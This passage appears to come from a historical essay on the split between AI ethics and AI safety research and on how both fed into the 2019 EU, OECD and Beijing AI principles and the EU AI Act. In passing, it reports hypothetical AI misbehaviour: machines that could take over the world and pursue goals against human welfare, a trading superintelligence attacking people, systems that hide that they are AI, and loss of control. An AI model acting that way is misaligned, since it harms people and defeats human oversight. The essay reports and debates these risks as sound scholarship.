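Crawford and Calo (2016) made the argument more fully in *Nature* that October. They wrote that hospitals and courtrooms were already using AI systems, but that nobody had an agreed method for assessing the systems' lasting effects on people. For example, police in Chicago used a program to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the program made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

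Another program predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the program learned to treat them as safe. An engineer who studied only the program could easily miss that the hospital's rules had caused the error.

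Crawford and Calo wanted lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and others to study AI systems at every stage from conception to regulation, and asked governments, foundations and companies to fund this work. They thought public debate had been dominated by hypothetical cases, such as a machine that destroys humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to hit. The driverless car case leaves out whether the money for such cars would be better spent on public transport. They still called thought experiments valuable, which was milder than Crawford's judgement in her essay.

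The argument depends on money and attention being limited, and it has moral force because people who are already being harmed would have to wait. If a court detains someone because of a faulty score, she loses months of her life whatever researchers eventually conclude about superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller call the worry about this delay "deferred justice".

Others opposed long-term work for different reasons. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could yet do anything productive about either. According to Baum, many engineers also feared losing respectability, or remembered earlier AI booms that had ended in disappointment. Engineers with these worries might have had little interest in present harms, such as those from courtroom risk scores, either.

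### The case for early work

Baum, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, traces much of the concern about AI in the distant future to the same principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong. If every life counts equally, then arguably the lives of people not yet born do too. This premise underlies the effective altruists' concern with even small risks of extinction.

The argument can also work without future generations. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2016, so a project that reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing them all by one in a million would save 7,500 lives on average. But it is hard to know whether a project would reduce the chance by one in a million or one in a trillion, or even increase it. Nobody could measure how much a paper on the shutdown problem changed the odds, whereas ProPublica could count defendants. Someone who cares about future generations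 could therefore still refuse to act on such an estimate.

Safety researchers had a better answer to the objection that the danger was too far off. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI being close. A danger 30 years away needs work now if the solution will take 30 years to find, but can wait if engineers could solve it in five. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable the work was at the time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

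Safety researchers could also argue that hardly anyone else was doing the work, and that one more researcher may matter a great deal in such a small field. But a field can be small because there is little useful to do in it yet, which was Ng's point.

### Did one concern crowd out the other?

The argument that concern about future risks distracts from present harms is weakest when applied to funding. The safety field was still small in 2016, and many of its donors had chosen it because they feared human extinction. Baum argues that for people with that outlook, advanced AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all with present-day AI. If these donors had lost interest in AI, they might have given little of the money to civil-rights lawyers.

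Attention is easier to divert, because newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. Bostrom and Musk may have had the advantage in the press, but many speakers at the White House's 2016 AI workshops, which Crawford and Calo helped to organise, stressed short-term concerns over long-term ones. Baum thinks officials welcomed this because politicians and the public generally care more about the present.

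Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds that publicity for one subject can increase interest in a related one. He cites two preliminary studies. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after open letters about the danger of advanced AI made the news. The release of GPT-4 that spring could explain this result, since it made every question about AI more newsworthy. The other study was an experiment in which people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more willing to support action on problems in AI ethics. Neither study can establish what happened in the 2010s.

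Häggström, a mathematician whose own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This may be because safety researchers generally accept that biased systems exist and do harm, and so have little reason to want research on them stopped, whereas a critic who thinks the threat of extinction is imaginary will regard all the money spent on it as wasted.

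### Four questions behind two labels

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" made the dispute worse. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can imply that it will soon pass, or that the people who work on it are short-sighted. Prunkl and Whittlestone also found that writers defined the labels inconsistently. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already facing, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

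Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed instead placing each project separately on four dimensions that the usual labels combine: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Each dimension is a matter of degree. Two well-known projects from 2018 illustrate the distinctions that the labels obscure.

| | *Gender Shades* | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Programs already on sale | Technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years |
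| Impacts | Errors now, and perhaps lasting habits of surveillance | Attacks within a few years, and perhaps lasting political damage |
| Certainty | High, because the researchers measured error rates | Mixed, because many of the attacks were forecasts |
| Extremity | Unequal treatment of large groups | From propaganda to lethal drone attacks |

The malicious-use report covers near-term technology, but the Future of Humanity Institute, which people usually classed as long-term, helped write it. Much of the report is also too speculative for a reader who wants documented harm. *Gender Shades* documents errors, but the use of facial recognition could change how people behave in public for decades.

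Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that dividing research into present harms and future risks had led researchers to neglect questions that fall between the two, such as how present systems affect privacy and inequality over many years. They classed most of their own research as work on these questions, so they had a stake in this conclusion. They thought the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge covered a much wider range of questions than AI Now did.

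The four questions still don't explain why people choose different projects. Some disagreements are factual, such as whether AI will improve suddenly. Others are moral, such as whether to help the worst-off first, or whether people alive today have a special claim. Two researchers could agree on every forecast and still disagree on the moral questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state such assumptions openly. They praised Dafoe for stating that his governance agenda focused on extreme risks, though they thought he could have explained his reasons more fully.

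### Proposals for common work

Baum (2016) had already replied to Crawford in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with three measures meant to serve both concerns. He wanted AI researchers to aim for social benefit as well as technical progress, and he wanted more research on making AI safe and beneficial. He also wanted closer ties between governments and computer scientists, whose high industry salaries and frequent distrust of regulation kept them out of public service.

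Baum's example of shared research was preventing side effects. A military drone sent to kill terrorists might kill civilians, and a future superintelligence designed to trade shares might attack people. The two cases are comparable as engineering problems, but a campaigner against armed drones may also object to killing the intended targets, and research on side effects would not address that objection.

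In their 2019 article against the split, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that each camp had practical reasons to use the other's work. Today's decisions could shape later systems, and people working on current disputes could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. A city buying street cameras, for example, might want to know what software could do with the footage in ten years.

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. A civil-rights lawyer and a safety researcher could both support a law that lets outsiders test a company's AI systems, the lawyer to look for discrimination and the researcher to look for dangerous abilities. They might disagree about the details, since the lawyer would want to publish the results and the researcher might want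 to keep some of them secret.

### How separate were the groups?

Roytburg and Miller found in *Mind the Gap!* that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within a group, but this figure depends on how they sorted papers and authors. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

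Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its matches with safety terms by its matches with either list. A paper with six safety matches and two ethics matches would score 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0, and "mixed" otherwise. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

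A single stray term was enough to make an author mixed, so the 51 percent of those authors who were mixed are weaker evidence against a deep divide than they may seem. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the paper would have needed to score both 1 and 0. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other when they calculated the overall share. Their separate figures, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, also fit a two-way split.

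If two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would be within a group. The observed share is 83.1 percent, but the method accounts for some of the difference. Writing a safety paper together raises both co-authors' safety scores, so co-authors tend to be placed on the same side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors at random, which does not correct for this. Researchers probably do prefer to work with their own side, but less strongly than the observed share suggests.

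They also counted how many co-author links separate people in different groups. Within five links, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. This gap is noticeable but much smaller than the one in the share of collaborations.

The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the two groups, and the top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields depended on a few individuals. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the shares were still 52.9 and 86.4 percent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others.

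These figures cannot show how separate the groups were in 2019, because the earliest papers are from 2020. Conference papers also leave out campaigners, most legal scholarship and people who read one another's work without writing together. In the 2010s the Partnership on AI and the IEEE's committees brought members of both groups into the same organisations, though they often worked on different subjects. Differences in training may have kept people apart as much as differences in belief. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than others did.

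### Transhumanism and eugenics

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper presented on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They claimed that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence descend from the eugenics movement in Britain and the United States. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong.

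Eugenicists tried to improve the inherited qualities of a population, often by force. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people, according to the University of Fribourg. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper distinguishes this first wave of eugenics from a second, which relies on genetic technology and usually leaves the choice to parents.

The biologist Julian Huxley was a direct link between eugenics and transhumanism. He named transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia, which published a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited qualities were getting worse.

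At least two of the safety organisations had clear links to transhumanism, through Bostrom's part in the World Transhumanist Association and Yudkowsky's original wish to hasten the singularity. The connection is much weaker for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which grew out of mainstream computer science. Globaia cautions that many people associated with these movements do not hold all the views described. The paper mainly criticises the race to build general AI, which MIRI now wants to stop.

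In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, since it covers seven loosely connected beliefs. A person can hold one of them and reject most of the others.

The main reply is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered statistical regression. ProPublica used a later form of regression to show that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores, and Galton's views are no reason to doubt the result.

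Häggström thinks the crucial issue is whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and he accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. His case rests on three claims: that it is possible to build machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, that developers could do so in the fairly near future, and that unless they take care, such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. A critic has to dispute one of these claims, regardless of who first made it. Häggström also speculates about the psychology of ethicists who dismiss the risk, but their motives cannot show that they are wrong.

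Who makes an argument matters more when the argument depends on trust. Nobody can check an estimate that a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million, so readers have to rely on the judgement of the people who made the estimate. Readers can therefore reasonably ask whether those people all came from the same small community, and whose idea of a good future they had in mind.

Separately from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres object that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but not one that is supposed to be able to do anything. They urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks, which is close to what Eric Drexler described at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019.

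## How far their ideas reached the policy texts of 2019

People on both sides of the dispute over present harms and future risks wrote principles for AI, and such documents multiplied from 2016. The Partnership on AI published its tenets that year, the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar Principles in January 2017, and Google issued its principles in June 2018. By the spring of 2019, a Finnish financial group, a trade union federation, a video-game software maker and several radiology societies had also written guidelines.

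### Eighty-four documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 of these texts. They found 27 through four web pages that listed AI guidelines, and 28 more by searching Google for six phrases, such as "ethical AI", and checking up to 200 results for each. Another 17 came from the references in documents already found, and 12 from monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019. To qualify, a text had to come from an institution, recommend a course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

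One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining decisions, disclosing information |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, lack of bias, access, redress |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, legal liability |
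| Privacy | 47 | Control of personal information |
| Doing good | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, and documents that shared a principle often meant different things by it. Some wanted companies to be transparent about their source code, while others wanted them to disclose the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data-protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, and companies mostly proposed technical solutions. On justice, companies wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias. Some documents promised that AI would benefit customers, others humanity or "all sentient creatures".

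The principles can also conflict. A company might collect more data about minorities to make its system less biased, but this gives those people less control over their personal information. Jobin and colleagues found little agreement on which principle should take priority in such cases, or on who should enforce the principles.

Of the 84 documents, 20 came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and 19 from EU institutions and other member states. None came from China or from an African or South American country. The choice of languages probably explains part of this.

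Eight of the documents came wholly or partly from the organisations described above. AI Now wrote three, and the IEEE wrote two successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The others were the Asilomar Principles, the Partnership's tenets and the malicious-use report that the Future of Humanity Institute helped to write. Because each version is counted as a separate document, the totals exaggerate how many groups agreed independently.

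### What the guidelines left out

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) chose 21 guidelines that he considered important in the international debate. They included the same eight documents, except that he used the IEEE's first version instead of its second. The organisations supplied 38 percent of his sample, compared with less than 10 percent of the larger one. This suggests that their texts were unusually prominent, though the sample reflects one researcher's judgement of which documents mattered.

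Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents. Hagendorff noticed that engineers already had technical remedies for these problems. He found much less about the harms of AI that software cannot reduce. Only AI Now's 2018 report discussed the low-paid workers who label data and the energy and materials that AI consumes. Only that report and the IEEE's first edition discussed protecting whistleblowers. None of the documents discussed companies funding university research, which the Abdalla brothers later studied.

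He also wrote that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats or a malevolent general AI. This is wrong as stated, because his sample included OpenAI's charter, the Asilomar Principles and the IEEE's 2016 draft, which all dealt with very capable AI. It would be fairer to say that these subjects were rare outside texts by people who already worked on them.

Hagendorff asked whether guidelines change what developers do and answered "No, most often not". He relied partly on the inconclusive experiment with the ACM's code. His better argument was that companies reward engineers for speed and nobody punishes them for ignoring a voluntary principle.

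### The European Union's 52 experts

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, or 26 including those from lobbying associations. The group had four experts in ethics and ten members from consumer and civil-rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought industry had too many seats.

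Jaan Tallinn was also a member. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, its researchers Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin contributed advice. Another member, Raja Chatila, chaired the IEEE Global Initiative. Google and IBM, both founders of the Partnership on AI, had representatives too.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) started from fundamental rights, derived five principles and ten requirements from them, and ended with a list of questions for checking a particular system. The principles were to do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be just and be explicable. AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, had published the same five principles a few weeks earlier, and Floridi sat on the expert group.

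AI4People had compiled its list by comparing six earlier documents, including the Asilomar Principles, the Partnership's tenets and the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. This is the clearest route from the organisations to an official European text. But AI4People sorted the principles it found under four headings long familiar in medical ethics and added only a fifth, explicability. These headings left out almost everything distinctive about the originals, such as Asilomar's conditions for developing superintelligence.

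The group received more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It had dropped the principle of doing good. It had also merged the ten requirements into six and added a seventh:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
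4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being, the new one
7. Accountability

Compliance was voluntary, but Klöver and Fanta found the result remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes. For example, developers were expected to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it.

### Red lines and a footnote

The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

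Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* describes an early version of the guidelines with a section on applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December called them "critical concerns" instead, so the group had removed the heading before the public could comment. On 19 March 2019 Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained, and he blamed the industry members. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta.

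Metzinger called the outcome ethics washing. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that he was not proud of the compromise but considered it the best text of its kind in the world. He also dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. This complaint is weaker than the charge of ethics washing, because the December draft had defined trust in AI to include trust in the laws and businesses behind it.

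In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl defended the guidelines as the work of a very diverse group. Another member of the group, writing in DataEthics' *A human-centric approach to AI*, said that it had considered red lines from the outset, but acknowledged that the final text described the concerns only in very general terms. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* reports that the published guidelines still warned about tracking people, scoring them without their knowledge, and autonomous weapons.

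A voluntary document can tell legislators what experts consider unacceptable, but it does this less clearly if everything is open to negotiation. This holds even if, as is reasonable to argue, prohibitions belong in law and a voluntary red line would have stopped nobody. The group's own policy recommendations, published that June, proposed banning the mass scoring of individuals. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* urged the Commission to lay down the red lines itself.

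The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had written about AI systems that might become independent of people, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but worth considering. Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave if the passage stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. The group kept a footnote saying that some members regarded superintelligence as a possible long-term risk and many others thought it unrealistic.

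The mathematician Olle Häggström had also worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines. Häggström (2019) acknowledged in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of them reached the final version. The section was also dropped, even though Tallinn had a seat on the group.

### The OECD and Beijing principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. All 36 member governments supported them, and six other countries signed up. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and explainable, and work safely and securely, with someone accountable for it. In June the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from this text.

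More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups did the preparatory work for the OECD text. They included staff of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the two hosts of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The preamble acknowledges work on AI by other governmental and non-governmental bodies but does not name any of their principles. Governments negotiated the final wording in private, so it is hard to tell which proposals they dropped.

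Three days after the OECD released its principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published its own with Chinese universities and companies. Hagendorff notes that China's science ministry backed them. In his comparison, both texts cover privacy, accountability, fairness, transparency, safety, the common good, human oversight and social inclusion. The Beijing text is 766 words long, compared with 3,249 for the OECD's. It also encourages research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence, which the OECD text does not mention.

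The two groups worked under very different political systems, so they may have wanted different things even where they used the same words. A government can promise privacy from companies without accepting limits on its own surveillance. The groups could also have arrived at the same words without copying each other, because both could draw on the same earlier documents. Yi Zeng, who led the work in Beijing, had co-written a comparison of existing AI principles in 2018.

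### Three grades of evidence

Similar wording is the weakest evidence that an organisation influenced a policy text. For example, the phrase "meaningful human control" appears in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter on weapons. It also appears in a European Parliament resolution of September 2018, which the EU group's December draft supported, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019). But Article 36, a British campaign group, had been using the phrase since 2013, so the Parliament may not have taken it from the letter.

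A citation or a seat on the drafting committee is better evidence, because it shows that the drafters knew of the organisation's work, though they may have rejected it. The best evidence is a change in the text traceable to a particular intervention.

| Text | Similar wording | Citation or membership | Traceable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same five principles as AI4People in the draft | AI4People drew on three of the organisations' texts; Tallinn and Chatila were members | Red lines and the section on long-term risks removed |
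| OECD principles | Transparency, safety, accountability | Berkman Klein staff among the experts; no outside principles named | None known |
| Beijing principles | Most of the OECD's themes, and superintelligence | Yi Zeng had studied earlier principles | None known |

The only traceable changes in these three texts went against people who shared the safety organisations' concerns. There was a clearer success on a much smaller scale in Massachusetts, where legislators changed their bill on pretrial risk scores after a letter that the Initiative's host centres had helped to write.

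### When experts and employees succeeded

Belfield looked at activism by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019 and asked what made it effective. He borrowed five conditions for experts' influence from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. Experts are most persuasive when the issue is prominent and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, when the subject is technical and has good data, when policy is at an early stage, and when they agree among themselves.

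He thought AI researchers had met these conditions fairly well. By organising early, they had helped to set the terms in which governments discussed AI. He expected this to become harder as those terms settled and the subject became more political. They also lacked data on victims of autonomous weapons, because armies had not yet used these weapons.

The conditions help explain what happened to Metzinger's proposals. He had access to the drafters, and the policy was at an early stage, but the experts were divided. Industry opposed the red lines, and two prominent academics opposed the section on long-term risks.

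For employees, Belfield considered how vulnerable the company was, how easily it could replace them, and how committed they were to acting together. Google depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, whereas a company such as Palantir, which sells to a few large clients, is less vulnerable to bad publicity. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly.

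Google employees' best-known victory was over Project Maven, and in October 2018 the company also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Protests at other companies over work for American immigration agencies produced no result as clear. Two Google employees complained that opposing one project at a time had become "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Belfield's most useful idea may be one in an appendix, that the government, a company's managers and its staff can each block a military AI project because it needs all three to agree. A weapons treaty, by contrast, needs many governments to act. This difference fits the results better than the five conditions do, because experts met most of those conditions on weapons and still did not get a treaty.

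He chose his examples to illustrate the subject, and a study of failed petitions might be less encouraging. He also listed the EU guidelines among the community's contributions, and he had advised the group that wrote them.

### What became binding law

Belfield reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had strongly indicated that new European rules would build on the expert group's work. Some of the group's members soon doubted this. They complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission's February 2020 policy paper had mostly ignored their detailed proposals.

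The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, took up more of them. Its preamble names the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements. A preamble creates no duties, so how far the Act puts them into law depends on what its articles require people to do.

| Proposal in 2019 | Position in the AI Act by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forbid the scoring of citizens | Banned since February 2025 where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
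| Forbid automatic identification by face | Police may not do this live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person |
| Forbid AI that conceals what it is | Makers must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious |
| Forbid research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act exempts military systems |
| Require human oversight, sound data and robustness | Duties for high-risk systems, postponed until December 2027 at the earliest |
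| Consider long-term risks | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025 |

Three of Metzinger and Bergmann's four red lines survived in some form, though with conditions and exceptions they had not wanted. The high-risk category includes software that police use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, the kind of prediction ProPublica had examined in Florida. The Act leaves most of the environmental requirement to voluntary codes.

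The concern that the experts had reduced to a footnote also returned in the Act's preamble, which lists problems of controlling a model and keeping it aligned with human intent among the large-scale risks. Safety researchers had been warning of these problems for two decades, but legislators added the rules on general-purpose models only while revising the Commission's 2021 proposal, and settled them after the release of ChatGPT.
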